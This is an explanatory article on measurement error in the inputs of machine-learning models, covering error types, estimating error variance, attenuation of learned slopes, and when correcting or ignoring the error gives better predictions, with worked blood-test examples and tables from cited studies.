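# Measurement error in the inputs of machine-learning models, and when to model it or ignore it

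## What measurement error in inputs is and how its size is found

Measurement error is the difference between a recorded value and the value a perfect measurement would give. Kitchen scales, blood analysers and diet questionnaires all produce it, in very different amounts. It matters in machine learning because models learn only from recorded values, which most methods treat as exact. In *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data*, McCoy, Wooten and Peterson (2026) find such error across medicine, economics, environmental science and survey research, and note that modern statistical learning typically ignores it.

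Supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, trains a model on examples that pair inputs with a known outcome, such as a patient's blood values with the presence of an infection, or a flat's floor area with its price. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the outcomes in the examples. The user then enters the inputs of a new case, and the model predicts the unknown outcome. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as predicting an outcome from inputs, whatever the kind of model, and lists error-prone measurements among the reasons predictions stay uncertain.

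X is the true input, W is the measured input, U is the error that separates them, and Y is the outcome. The outcome depends on X, but the training data contain only pairs of W and Y. X often can't be measured exactly in practice. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) let X stand for the most precise measurement available because, they note, clinics can hardly ever obtain error-free measurements.

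A wrong label, such as a mistaken diagnosis in the training data, is an error in Y, not in the inputs. A missing value means there is no W. In a deliberate attack, someone chooses the change to the input that will harm the model most, whereas a thermometer's errors have nothing to do with the model. Real records can combine these problems. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) gives the example of a wrong date of diagnosis, which means that the patient's "baseline" values come from the wrong moment and the time from diagnosis to outcome is also wrong.

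### The forms that error takes

Anyone who steps on a bathroom scale five times in a minute will see slightly different readings, some above and some below a weight that has not changed. This is classical error:

W = X + U,

where U averages zero and is independent of both X and Y. Independence has a useful consequence for the variance, the average squared distance of values from their mean (its square root is the standard deviation). The variances of independent quantities add up, so var(W) = var(X) + var(U). Recorded values are more spread out than true ones.

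Systematic error has a direction, and Luijken and colleagues write it as W = ψ + θX + U, where ψ is a constant shift and θ is a change of scale. A shift appears when a hospital switches to another manufacturer's blood glucose monitor with a different calibration. Self-reported weight is the usual example of a change of scale, since people tend to under-report their weight, and heavier people do so more. If ψ = 2 and θ = 0.95, a person who weighs 60 kg reports 59 kg on average, and a person who weighs 100 kg reports 97 kg.

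Berkson error, which the statistician Joseph Berkson described in 1950, turns the classical equation round:

X = W + U,

with U now independent of the recorded value. Suppose that a study gives every resident of a region the same air pollution figure. The resident beside the main road breathes in more than the figure and the one next to the park less, so the true values scatter around the recorded one. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* locates the origin of Berkson error in exactly this practice of assigning a group's average to each of its members, and that of classical error in an imprecise device. Here the true values have the larger spread, because var(X) = var(W) + var(U). The two forms can occur together, for instance when the regional monitor is itself imprecise.

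Differential error depends on the outcome even when the true input is known. A person who has just received a cancer diagnosis may search their memory for past exposures more thoroughly than a healthy person who answers the same questionnaire. Recording the inputs before the outcome does not rule out differential error. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists the belief that it does among five myths about measurement error. In the paper's counterexample, people with a strong family history of a disease recall that history more accurately and are also more likely to fall ill later. Luijken and colleagues add that the prediction model itself can lead to differential error. Once doctors know that a model uses body weight, they may weigh the patients they worry about and ask the others what they weigh.

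### Variation from the instrument and from the body

A blood count can differ between Monday and Thursday because the analyser is imprecise or because the blood has changed. Laboratory medicine calls the first analytical variation, which is the disagreement between repeated measurements of the same specimen. It calls the second biological variation, which is the fluctuation of a person's actual level around their own average, the homeostatic set point. Flatland, Baral and Freeman (2020), in *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation*, a review for veterinarians, conclude that a single laboratory result is one of a range of possible values.

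Whether biological variation counts as error depends on the definition of X. If the outcome depends on the state of the blood at the moment of the draw, X is the count at that moment and U includes only the analyser's imprecision. If the outcome depends on the person's usual level, X is that level and U also includes the day's fluctuation. The second definition is common in epidemiology, where a single blood pressure reading often has to represent a person's blood pressure over years.

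*Everything is Varied* (Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the separation with simulated white-blood-cell counts, in billions of cells per litre. Because the counts are simulated, each patient's usual level and standard deviation are known. For the second of the two patients, they are 6.6 and 1. This patient has three blood draws, each read twice.

| Draw | First reading | Second reading | Difference | Half the squared difference |
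|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.76 | 6.75 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 8.55 | 7.19 | 1.36 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 5.46 | 5.44 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The six readings have a mean of 6.69 and a standard deviation of 1.06, close to the values used in the simulation. Campagner and colleagues estimate the analytical part by averaging the standard deviations within the three draws, which gives 0.23. Because variances add, the biological variance is 1.06² − 0.23² = 1.12 − 0.05 = 1.07, and the biological standard deviation is its square root, about 1.03. (The paper reports 1.07 as the standard deviation, but that is the variance.) On these figures, nearly all of the variation comes from the patient, and a more precise analyser would hardly reduce it.

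For *Effect of water intake on routine laboratory test parameters in healthy adults*, Zhai, Yu and colleagues (2026) drew blood from 38 healthy students five times at half-hour intervals and analysed every sample twice. For the white-cell count, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) was 2.6% for analytical variation and 5.8% for biological variation within a person. The database of the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine, which mostly covers day-to-day variation, gives 11.1% for the biological variation. The difference in time span probably explains much of the gap, since Flatland and colleagues warn that samples taken close together resemble one another and make the variation look smaller. A figure from a two-hour study would therefore understate the error in a model that uses one blood test to represent a person's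 usual state.

Fasting, exercise, transport and storage add further error before the sample reaches the analyser. Careful laboratory practice can control most of this error, but it is not negligible. In a second group of 33 students, Zhai and colleagues found that the mean white-cell count fell from 5.99 to 5.43 in the hour after the students drank half a litre of water.

### Estimating the error variance from repeated readings

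With one reading per person, we can't tell how much of the variation is error. Suppose white-cell counts in a group of patients have a variance of 5. The true counts could have a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1, or the reverse, and the recorded values would look the same. Collecting more patients only makes the estimate of the total variance more precise. The outcomes don't generally help either. McCoy and colleagues note that when everything follows a normal distribution with unknown variances, even a simple linear model of W and Y can't determine how much of the variance is error.

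A second reading of each person changes this. Write the two readings as W₁ = X + U₁ and W₂ = X + U₂. Subtracting one from the other removes the unknown true value:

W₁ − W₂ = U₁ − U₂.

If the errors in two measurements of the same person are independent and have the same variance, var(U), the difference between the measurements has variance 2·var(U). Half the squared difference, averaged over many people, therefore estimates the error variance. Bland and Altman (1996), in *Statistics Notes*, give this rule for pairs. For more than two measurements per person, they compute each person's variance, average the variances, and take the square root of the average to get the standard deviation of the error.

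The table above shows that the order of these steps matters. The mean of its last column is 0.308, so the second patient's analytical standard deviation is about 0.56, more than twice the 0.23 of Campagner and colleagues. They averaged standard deviations, which gives too low a figure whenever the spread differs between draws, and they divided by the number of readings instead of by one less, which halves the variance of a pair. Biological variation is still larger, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 by the same subtraction, but the analyser's share of the variance rises from about a twentieth to more than a quarter. The more serious weakness is that the example has only three pairs, far too few for a real application, and one discordant pair accounts for practically the whole estimate.

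*Measurement in Health and Disease*, a University of York lecture by the statistician Martin Bland, uses a larger data set. It contains four blows from each of 28 schoolchildren into a meter that records the peak flow of air in litres per minute. The pooled variance within children is 385, which gives a standard deviation of 19.6. About 95% of single readings should then lie within 38.5 litres per minute of the child's own average. The same data can be used to estimate how much the true values vary between children. The average of four blows still contains a quarter of the error variance, and subtracting that quarter from the variance of the children's averages gives a standard deviation of 57.35 for the true values.

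The calculation assumes that the error is equally large everywhere on the scale. In the lecture, a plot of each child's standard deviation against the child's mean shows no tendency for one to rise with the other for peak flow. For cotinine in saliva, a marker of exposure to tobacco smoke, the error grows with the level, so a single standard deviation would be too large for lightly exposed children and too small for more heavily exposed ones. The usual remedies are to transform the data, often with logarithms, or to state the error as a percentage, which is 67% for cotinine.

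Repeated readings also reduce the error. The mean of k readings with independent errors has an error variance of var(U)/k. Which errors are independent depends on what was repeated. Running one specimen through the analyser ten times reduces the error from the analyser's imprecision but not from the day's biological fluctuation. Reducing that error requires specimens from different days. Flatland and colleagues give a formula for the number of specimens needed to bring the average within a chosen distance of the set point. With the 2.6% and 11.1% above, it takes about five blood draws for the average to come within 10% of a person's usual white-cell count with 95% probability. For cats, according to their review, it takes 14.

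### The reliability ratio

An error with a standard deviation of 1 is a nuisance if true values range widely and ruinous if they hardly differ. The reliability ratio expresses this relation:

λ = var(X) / (var(X) + var(U)).

Under classical error the denominator is var(W), and λ is the share of the recorded variance that comes from the true input. It is 1 for a perfect instrument and approaches 0 as the error variance grows relative to the true variance. In the group with a recorded variance of 5, a true variance of 4 and an error variance of 1 give λ = 4/5 = 0.8, while a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 4 would give 0.2. An error variance of 1 is realistic for a single white-cell count, since the second patient's readings had a standard deviation of 1.06. For the children's peak flow, λ is 57.35² / (57.35² + 19.63²), or 0.895.

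When each person has two readings, the correlation between them equals λ, because the readings share only X and so their covariance equals var(X). The York lecture applies this to 164 children whose lung volume (the air breathed out in one second) was measured twice, a few weeks apart, and obtains 0.82. Bland then splits the children at a first reading of 1.5 litres. The correlation drops to 0.54 in the lower group and 0.73 in the upper one, although the standard deviation of the error barely changes (0.10 litre for all the children, 0.09 and 0.11 for the two groups). Lung volume varies less within each group, so the same error makes up a larger share of the variance.

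Reliability therefore depends on the population as well as the instrument. In a group whose true white-cell counts have a variance of 1 instead of 4, the same blood test has λ = 0.5. For a new population, it is better to use the published error variance to recompute λ than to reuse the published λ.

### What repeated readings cannot show

If a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high, subtracting one reading from another cancels the error along with the true weight. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, state that in general, repeats of the same measurement cannot reveal ψ or θ. Repeats also cannot reveal errors that recur within a person. Someone who leaves biscuits out of a food diary in March will probably leave them out in June. If this personal bias, B, is independent of the true intake, X, the covariance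 of two diaries becomes var(X) + var(B). The calculation then counts the bias as true variation between people, and λ comes out too high.

Researchers can learn most of what is otherwise hidden about the error from a validation sample, in which some cases also receive a better measurement. Plotting W against the better value shows the shift, scale and scatter directly, and doing so separately for people with and without the outcome shows whether the error is differential. Keogh and White call this the ideal, but it is often impossible. For example, no instrument measures a person's usual diet. Objective biological measures of intake exist for total energy and a few nutrients, but they cost too much for large samples. Researchers can use data from another study instead if the error has the same properties there. According to *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration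 summary statistics* (2026), the established correction methods for models of survival times all require a validation data set, replicate measurements or a known error distribution. Researchers seldom collect data specifically to meet these requirements. Van Smeden and colleagues report that about half of the original articles in highly ranked epidemiology journals mention measurement error as a possible limitation, but that empirical investigations of it remain rare.

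The easiest way to find the size of the error is to use the device maker's specification. McCoy and colleagues justify treating the error variance as known partly by arguing that many medical devices have a known variance. A laboratory can also estimate it from repeated measurements. Flatland and colleagues recommend at least 10 to 20, preferably on pooled patient specimens, because commercial control material can give different results from real blood. But both methods cover only the instrument's error, not the biological variation within a patient. For the white-cell count, analytical variation of 2.6% and biological variation of 11.1% combine to 11.4%, and the analyser contributes only about a twentieth of the combined variance. If the model's X is the patient's usual level, relying on the specification alone would therefore understate the error variance by a factor of about 20.

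## How noisy inputs flatten what a model learns, and why that can be right

Random error in an input makes the relationship that a model learns flatter than the real one. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect in 1904, and statisticians call it attenuation or regression dilution. It follows from the reliability ratio, and it affects neural networks as much as straight-line fits. If a model will only ever receive noisy inputs, though, the flattened relationship usually predicts best.

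### One noisy input

Let the outcome follow a straight line in the true input,

Y = βX + ε,

where β is the slope and ε is random noise in the outcome. (Counting X and Y from their averages removes the intercept.) The naive model has no access to X, so it fits a line to pairs of W and Y by least squares, which means that it takes the slope with the smallest average squared error. In a large sample, this slope is the covariance of W and Y divided by the variance of W. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, works out both quantities for classical error:

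cov(W, Y) = cov(X + U, βX + ε) = β·var(X)

var(W) = var(X) + var(U)

The error U is independent of X and ε, so it drops out of the covariance, but it stays in the variance. Dividing one by the other gives

slope = β·var(X) / (var(X) + var(U)) = λβ.

The reliability ratio is therefore also the factor by which the slope shrinks.

For example, let X be a patient's usual level of some blood marker, scaled to have a variance of 1. The outcome is Y = 2X + ε with var(ε) = 0.25, and the blood test adds an error with a variance of 0.5. X, ε and the test error are all normally distributed. Then λ = 1/1.5 = 2/3, and the naive model learns a slope of 1.33 instead of 2.

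On a scatter plot, error in the input moves each point sideways without changing its height. The cloud of points becomes wider but no taller, so the best line through it is less steep. Noise in the outcome moves points up as much as down on average at every value of W, so it makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it.

The formula for the slope contains neither the variance of ε nor the number of training cases. The fitted slope in the example typically differs from 1.33 by about 0.1 with 100 patients and by about 0.01 with 10,000, and it doesn't move towards 2 in either case. Ting, an astronomer, stresses this because colleagues tend to blame compressed predictions on inaccurate labels or on a shortage of extreme cases in the training data. In the paper's simulations, the labels are perfect and the true inputs cover their range evenly, yet the slope shrinks exactly as the formula predicts.

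Berkson error is an exception. Because the error U is independent of the measured value W, the covariance of W and Y is β·var(W), and the slope is β. Using one air pollution figure for a whole region therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't flatten a straight-line relationship.

### Several inputs

Most models have more than one input, and then the error in one of them can change what the model learns about the others. Brown, Weaver and Wolfson (2017), in *MEBoost*, give the general formula for a linear model. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the true inputs and Δ that of the errors, the naive coefficients tend to

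(Σ + Δ)⁻¹ Σβ.

With a single input, this is λβ again. With several, a coefficient can shrink, grow or change sign, even if its own input has no error.

Suppose the example has a second blood marker, also with a variance of 1, which the laboratory measures exactly. This second marker has no effect of its own on the outcome, but it is correlated with the first.

| Correlation between the markers | Coefficient of the noisy marker (true value 2) | Coefficient of the exact marker (true value 0) | Mean squared prediction error |
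|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 1.09 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the exact marker gets the larger coefficient even though it has no effect on the outcome. Gruber and colleagues describe the main intuition about input errors as part of a noisy input's effect passing to inputs with less error. They treat a missing input as the limiting case. As the error grows, the noisy input becomes useless, and correlated inputs take over as much of its effect as they can. This transfer can also flip a coefficient's sign. If the exact marker lowered the outcome, with a coefficient of −0.3, its fitted coefficient would be +0.1 at a correlation of 0.5.

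Anyone who reads the coefficients as a guide to causes will be misled, but the transfer helps prediction. The exact marker carries information about the true level of the noisy one, and the prediction error falls as the correlation rises (last column of the table).

The same mechanism can almost remove attenuation when many inputs reflect one underlying quantity. A model given ten tests of the same marker, each with an independent error variance of 0.5, in effect uses their average, which has an error variance of 0.05. This raises the attenuation factor from 0.67 to 0.95. Ting examined a realistic case with simulated stellar spectra, which record a star's brightness at many wavelengths. A star's metal content affects many of these wavelengths. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, predictions of metal content covered 63% of the true range with the 10 most informative wavelengths and 85% with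 100.

This protection depends on the inputs being correlated. When Ting simulated up to 100 independent inputs, the factor was the same as for a single input. In the spectra, letting the stars' temperatures vary by up to 2,000 kelvin in either direction weakened the correlations between wavelengths. With 100 wavelengths and a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, the factor then fell from 0.998 to 0.81.

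### Curves and steps

A reading W is compatible with a range of true values, so the average outcome at that reading is an average of the true curve over this range. Averaging flattens bends more than straight lines. For a term in the nth power of X, Ting derives an approximate shrinkage factor of 1/(1 + n²·var(U)/var(X)). If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the true values' standard deviation, a linear term keeps 99% of its coefficient, a squared term 96% and a cubed term 92%. The exact figure depends on how the true values are distributed. For normally distributed inputs, the leading coefficient is multiplied by λⁿ, so a squared term would keep 98% with the same amount of error. In the running example, where λ = 2/3, it would keep only 44%.

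Measurement error flattens sharp steps the most. Suppose the outcome is 0 for every patient whose true marker level is below average and 1 for every patient above it. Among patients with a reading of 0.5, the true level is above average in 72% of cases, and among those with a reading of 1, in 88%. A model trained on the readings will therefore learn a gentle S-shaped curve instead of the sudden jump from 0 to 1. More data or a more flexible model would only estimate that curve more accurately.

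### The same flattening in a neural network

A neural network has no single slope that could shrink. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, tested whether this flexibility protects it from flattening, using the simple relationship y = 2x. The training set had 1,000 points with true inputs spread evenly between −5 and 5, and normally distributed error was added to those inputs. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units each, with more than 4,000 adjustable parameters. After training, Ting gave it 200 new noisy inputs and measured the slope of its predictions against the true outcomes. A slope of 1 would mean that the predictions cover the full true range.

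| Signal-to-noise ratio (true spread divided by error, both as standard deviations) | λ from the formula | Slope of the network's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.08 | about 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | about 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.90 | about 0.9 |

An ordinary straight-line fit gave nearly the same results. The compression also stayed the same when Ting varied the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights that guards against overfitting. This makes sense, because the network has correctly learned how y varies with the noisy inputs in its training data, so there is no overfitting for weight decay to reduce. The paper then proposes LatentNN, a method that estimates the true inputs together with the network's weights.

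### The best prediction from a noisy input

A new patient in the running example has a reading of 3, which is very high. The true level could be 3 with no error, or 2 with an error of +1. An error of that size is less likely than no error, but true levels of 2 are so much more common than true levels of 3 that this patient's true level is about 4.5 times as likely to be 2. The best guess of the true level is λ × 3 = 2, so the best prediction of the outcome is 4. Applying the true slope directly to the reading would give 6.

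Statisticians write this best prediction as E[Y|W], the average outcome among all cases with the same reading. No other prediction from W has a smaller mean squared error. For any rule g(W),

E[(Y − g(W))²] = E[(Y − E[Y|W])²] + E[(E[Y|W] − g(W))²].

The first term on the right-hand side doesn't depend on g. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if g(W) = E[Y|W]. In the running example, E[Y|W] = 2·E[X|W] = 2λW = 1.33W, which is the flattened line. E[Y|W] is exactly the target of a naive model trained on pairs of W and Y, and training it requires no information about the error.

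Even the best prediction from W is worse than a prediction from X would be. Gruber and colleagues split the variance of the outcome at a given reading into two parts:

var(Y|W) = E[var(Y|X) | W] + var(E[Y|X] | W).

One part of the error is the noise that would remain if X were known, which is 0.25 in the example. The other part arises because patients with the same reading have different true levels. Those levels have a variance of 1/3, which the slope of 2 turns into a variance of 4/3 in the outcome. This 4/3 is the information loss, which no model can avoid if it has only W. A model fitted at one level of input error and used at another also has a mismatch loss. The table below gives the mean squared error for all four combinations of training and use.

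| Inputs in training | Inputs in use | Learned slope | Noise in Y | Information loss | Mismatch loss | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Noisy | Noisy | 1.33 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Exact | Noisy | 2 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.25 |
| Noisy | Exact | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

The mismatch loss is the squared difference between the learned slope and the best slope, multiplied by the variance of the inputs the model receives in use. For a model trained on exact inputs and used on noisy ones, this is (2 − 1.33)² × 1.5 = 0.67.

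Suppose an analyst trains a model on noisy readings, notices the attenuation and divides the slope by λ to recover the true biological value of 2. If the clinic keeps using ordinary blood tests, this correction makes the model's predictions worse, raising the mean squared error by 42%, from 1.58 to 2.25.

Still, 1.58 is more than six times 0.25, so input error does great damage even when ignoring it is the best policy. Training can't recover the lost information, but better measurement can reduce the loss. If every patient had two independent blood tests, in training and in use, their average would have an error variance of 0.25. The information loss would drop from 1.33 to 0.80, and the naive model would learn a slope of 1.6 without any correction.

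### Whether the compression is a bias

Ting calls the compression a systematic bias, since high values come out too low and low values too high. In the running example, this is correct for patients grouped by true level. Those with a true level of 2 have readings that average 2 and outcomes that average 4, but their predictions average only 2.67. But a clinic can't group patients by true level. If it groups them by prediction instead, patients with a prediction of 2.67 have outcomes that average 2.67.

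Both statements describe the same model, but they hold different things fixed. In the 2024 derivation, Ting conditions the average prediction on the measured input but then replaces that input with the true one. This replacement is valid only for an average over many measurements of the same object.

With noisy inputs, no linear rule can pass both tests. Suppose a model predicts bW. When patients are grouped by true level, the predictions cover a fraction b/2 of the true range. When patients are grouped by prediction, the slope of the outcomes against the predictions is 1.33/b. Passing both tests would require both numbers to be 1, but their product is 2/3, or λ, whatever the value of b. The naive model has 0.67 and 1, and a model with the true slope has 1 and 0.67.

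Some of the compression would occur even with perfect inputs. *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (2026) traces it to minimising squared error, which pulls predictions towards the average, so that large outcomes are predicted too low and small ones too high. Few people would call a model with exact inputs and the true slope biased, but in the example its predictions still have a slope of 4/4.25, or 0.94, against the observed outcomes, because some patients have high outcomes by luck.

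Whether flattening is right therefore depends on the question. If a doctor wants to know what outcome to expect for patients with a given test result, the flattened prediction is correct. But flattening misleads an astronomer who wants to know how many very metal-poor stars the Milky Way contains. In one of Ting's settings, with 10 informative wavelengths and a 10% error in brightness, the network preserves only half of the true range. A star with a hundredth of the Sun's metal content would then appear to have about a thirtieth. It could be mistaken for a member of the galaxy's thick disk instead of its old outer halo, and the count of the rarest stars would be too low. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) describes a similar problem when researchers reuse predictions as data, because shrunken predictions weaken the treatment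 effects they estimate.

### What knowledge of the true relationship can add

The argument for E[Y|W] says what the best predictor is. It doesn't say that fitting W and Y directly is the best way to find it from a limited number of cases. Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Prediction in Measurement Error Models*, make this objection to those who would dismiss measurement error whenever the aim is prediction. Researchers often know something about how Y depends on X, for example that the relationship is a quadratic curve. They may also know how W arises from X. Together with the distribution of the true values, these two pieces determine how Y depends on W:

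f(Y, W) = ∫ f(Y|X) f(W|X) f(X) dX.

A direct fit of Y on W ignores the first two pieces and has to learn everything from the data, while an error-aware model uses them. The error-aware model's weak point is f(X), the distribution of the unobserved true values, which is hard to estimate. Jiang and Ma replace it with a working guess. They prove that their prediction intervals (ranges that should contain a chosen share of future outcomes) still have the right coverage in large samples if the guess is wrong, though the intervals may no longer be estimated as precisely as possible.

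Their simulations compare an error-aware method with two that ignore the error: a direct method, which fits a flexible curve to the measured inputs, and a naive method, which fits the known formula with W in place of X. The true relationship is a quadratic curve, the sine of that quadratic, or a bell-shaped function of it. The error is modest, with λ at about 0.87 in the simulation where the working guess for f(X) is correct and 0.92 in the one where it is wrong. All the methods' 90% intervals contained close to 90% of new outcomes, so shorter intervals mean better prediction. The table gives average lengths over 100 simulated data sets.

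| Guess for f(X) | True curve | Training cases | Error-aware | Direct | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Quadratic | 100 | 4.02 | 4.38 | 4.11 |
| Correct | Sine | 100 | 1.95 | 2.01 | 2.63 |
| Correct | Bell | 100 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Correct | Quadratic | 500 | 3.97 | 4.05 | 3.94 |
| Correct | Sine | 500 | 1.90 | 2.03 | 2.51 |
| Correct | Bell | 500 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | Quadratic | 100 | 2.91 | 3.41 | 2.84 |
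| Wrong | Sine | 100 | 1.54 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| Wrong | Bell | 100 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| Wrong | Quadratic | 500 | 2.79 | 2.68 | 2.62 |
| Wrong | Sine | 500 | 1.61 | 1.56 | 1.77 |
| Wrong | Bell | 500 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

With 100 training cases, the error-aware intervals are 3% to 15% shorter than the direct ones. With 500 cases and a correct guess, they are 2% to 6% shorter. With 500 cases and a wrong guess, the advantage disappears, and the direct intervals are about 4% shorter for two of the three curves. Jiang and Ma call the improvement substantial, which fits the small samples better than the large ones. We would expect this pattern if outside knowledge makes up for a shortage of data, and it doesn't contradict the case for E[Y|W].

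For the sine and bell curves, the naive intervals are the longest in every row, up to 35% longer than the error-aware ones. Averaging a sine curve over the possible true values doesn't give another curve from the same family, so the known formula is correct for the true input X but wrong for the measured input W. For the quadratic curve, the naive method does well, and in the simulation with a wrong guess it beats both competitors. The true values there are normally distributed, and with normal error, averaging a quadratic curve gives another quadratic curve. Ignoring the error did little or no harm where the model could still represent E[Y|W].

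Jiang and Ma also applied the methods to data from 669 people in an Alzheimer's disease study. They used a brain scan to predict the level of a protein in the spinal fluid, then used the prediction intervals to separate patients from healthy people. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the error-aware method scored 0.774, the direct method 0.778 and the naive method 0.776. These differences are far smaller than the variation between repeated splits of the data (about 0.02). This is expected, because the researchers assumed an error with a standard deviation of 10% of that of the scan values, which corresponds to a λ of 0.99 and leaves almost nothing to correct.

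### A correction that helped on noisy inputs

In 1995 the statistician John Buonaccorsi argued against correcting for measurement error in prediction, because future predictions will also use error-prone inputs. Brown and colleagues accept that in simple linear regression with a large sample, the uncorrected model does at least as well on such inputs, but in their own simulations correction seems to improve predictions.

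One simulation study compared three linear models that select a few relevant inputs from many. The lasso uses a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and it ignores measurement error. CoCoLasso is a lasso that first subtracts the error variance from the covariance matrix of the inputs. MEBoost builds up the coefficients in many small steps, choosing the direction of each step with a formula that allows for the error variance. Each simulated data set had 80 cases and 100 inputs, of which only 10 mattered, each with a true coefficient of 1. In the basic scenario, the true inputs had a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 0.75.

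| Method | Mean squared error on exact inputs | Mean squared error on noisy inputs | Share of the 90 irrelevant inputs wrongly included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso (no correction) | 7.13 | 11.63 | 25% |
| CoCoLasso | 6.30 | 12.53 | 9% |
| MEBoost | 4.86 | 10.65 | 14% |

On exact inputs, both corrections beat the lasso, as expected. On noisy inputs, MEBoost still did better, by 8%. The ten scenarios varied the kind of measurement error and the accuracy of the assumptions about it, and MEBoost had the lowest prediction error on noisy inputs in nine of them. In the other scenario, half of the inputs had no measurement error, and the lasso had a prediction error of 6.23, compared with 6.70 for MEBoost.

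The simulation's settings show how this is possible. With the noisy inputs, the smallest achievable mean squared error is 8.49, which requires a coefficient of 0.83 for each relevant input and 0 for the rest. Applying the true coefficients of 1 to the noisy inputs would give 9.75, a mismatch loss of only 1.26. The lasso's error is 3.14 above the minimum, mainly because it has fewer cases than inputs and so estimates the coefficients poorly, and it includes more than 20 irrelevant inputs. A method that estimates the coefficients better can therefore have a lower error than the lasso despite some mismatch. Buonaccorsi's argument concerns large samples, where this estimation error has vanished.

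Moreover, the correction itself probably doesn't explain MEBoost's advantage. CoCoLasso also corrects for measurement error, and on noisy inputs it did worse than the plain lasso in all ten scenarios. When Brown and colleagues gave MEBoost twice the true error variance, its error on noisy inputs fell slightly, to 10.21. They attribute the advantage to an additional setting, a threshold that controls how many coefficients change at each step and lets the method explore a wider range of models.

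Their application to real data supports this explanation. From 99 inputs, some of them self-reported food intake, they predicted how often participants in a nutrition trial had binged in the past month. The lasso had a mean squared error of 7.89 and the best version of MEBoost 5.61. Lowering the assumed error variance of the diet variables from 0.887 to 0.25 of their total variance raised MEBoost's error only to 5.97. Changing the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 raised it to 8.10, and changing it to 0.2 raised it to 22.35. The threshold clearly mattered more than the correction, although the exact figures are uncertain because the trial had 219 participants and fewer than a third of them served as test cases.

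A full correction removes the bias in the slope but makes the estimate more variable. For noisy future inputs, it also makes the slope steeper than the one that predicts best. Gruber and colleagues remark that researchers have hardly explored this trade-off, and how much correction is best for prediction in a finite sample remains largely open.

### When ignoring the error is optimal

A naive model is the best available predictor if all of the following hold.

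1. The aim is to predict Y from W with the smallest mean squared error. If a drug lowers the true marker level by 1, and the marker really causes the outcome, the outcome falls by 2. The naive slope would promise 1.33, so a question about changing X requires the true slope.
2. W and Y are related in the same way in use as in training. This requires the same measurement process and also the same distribution of true values, because λ depends on both.
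3. The model is flexible enough to represent E[Y|W]. A straight line is enough when the true relationship is straight and both the true values and the errors are normal. In the network experiment with true inputs between −5 and 5, a reading of 8 can't come from a true value above 5, so the best prediction levels off at the ends and a straight line is only an approximation.
4. The training set is large enough to make the estimation error negligible. In smaller samples, reliable knowledge of how Y depends on X, or simply a better way of selecting inputs, can outweigh the advantage of aiming directly at E[Y|W].
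5. Nothing is known about the error in an individual measurement beyond what W and the other inputs already reveal. If some readings are visibly more precise than others, the best prediction depends on that precision too.

The proof that E[Y|W] is the best prediction makes no assumption about how W came about, so the error need not be classical and may be skewed, systematic or even differential. If a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too high in both training and use, the model learns the relationship between the outcome and the inflated weights. The modeller also doesn't need to know how large the error is, and so can do without the repeated readings and validation samples that a correction would need.

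## When inputs are measured differently in training and in use

A constant shift in the inputs harms predictions only if it changes between training and use. If a clinic replaces a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high with a correct one after a model is trained, new readings are two kilograms lower than the training readings for people of the same weight, and every prediction shifts. A change in random error also harms predictions, because the best slope depends on λ but the model's slope is fixed. Luijken and colleagues call such a difference between training and use "measurement heterogeneity".

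Inputs are often measured differently in training and in use. Laboratories buy analysers from different manufacturers, one clinic takes blood pressure after five minutes' rest and another straight away, and radiologists disagree about what they see. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give three reasons why a successful test in one place doesn't show that a medical model will work elsewhere: measurements vary, patients differ between places, and both patients and measurements change over time.

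### The calibration slope after a change

The calibration slope is the slope of a regression of outcomes on predictions. In the linear case with classical error, a naive model predicts P = λ_train·β·W, where λ_train is the reliability ratio of the training inputs. In use,

cov(P, Y) = λ_train·β · β·var(X)

var(P) = (λ_train·β)² · var(W)

and dividing the first by the second gives

calibration slope = var(X) / (λ_train·var(W)) = λ_use / λ_train.

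The true slope β cancels. If the two reliability ratios are equal, the calibration slope is 1, however noisy the measurements are. If the inputs are noisier in use than in training, the calibration slope falls below 1 and the predictions are too extreme.

In the running example, the model learned a slope of 1.33 from blood tests with an error variance of 0.5. The table shows what happens when the error variance differs in use.

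| Error variance in use | Calibration slope | Best possible slope | Error with the best slope | Error with the naive slope (1.33) | Error with the true slope (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 (as in training) | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 2.47 | 4.25 |
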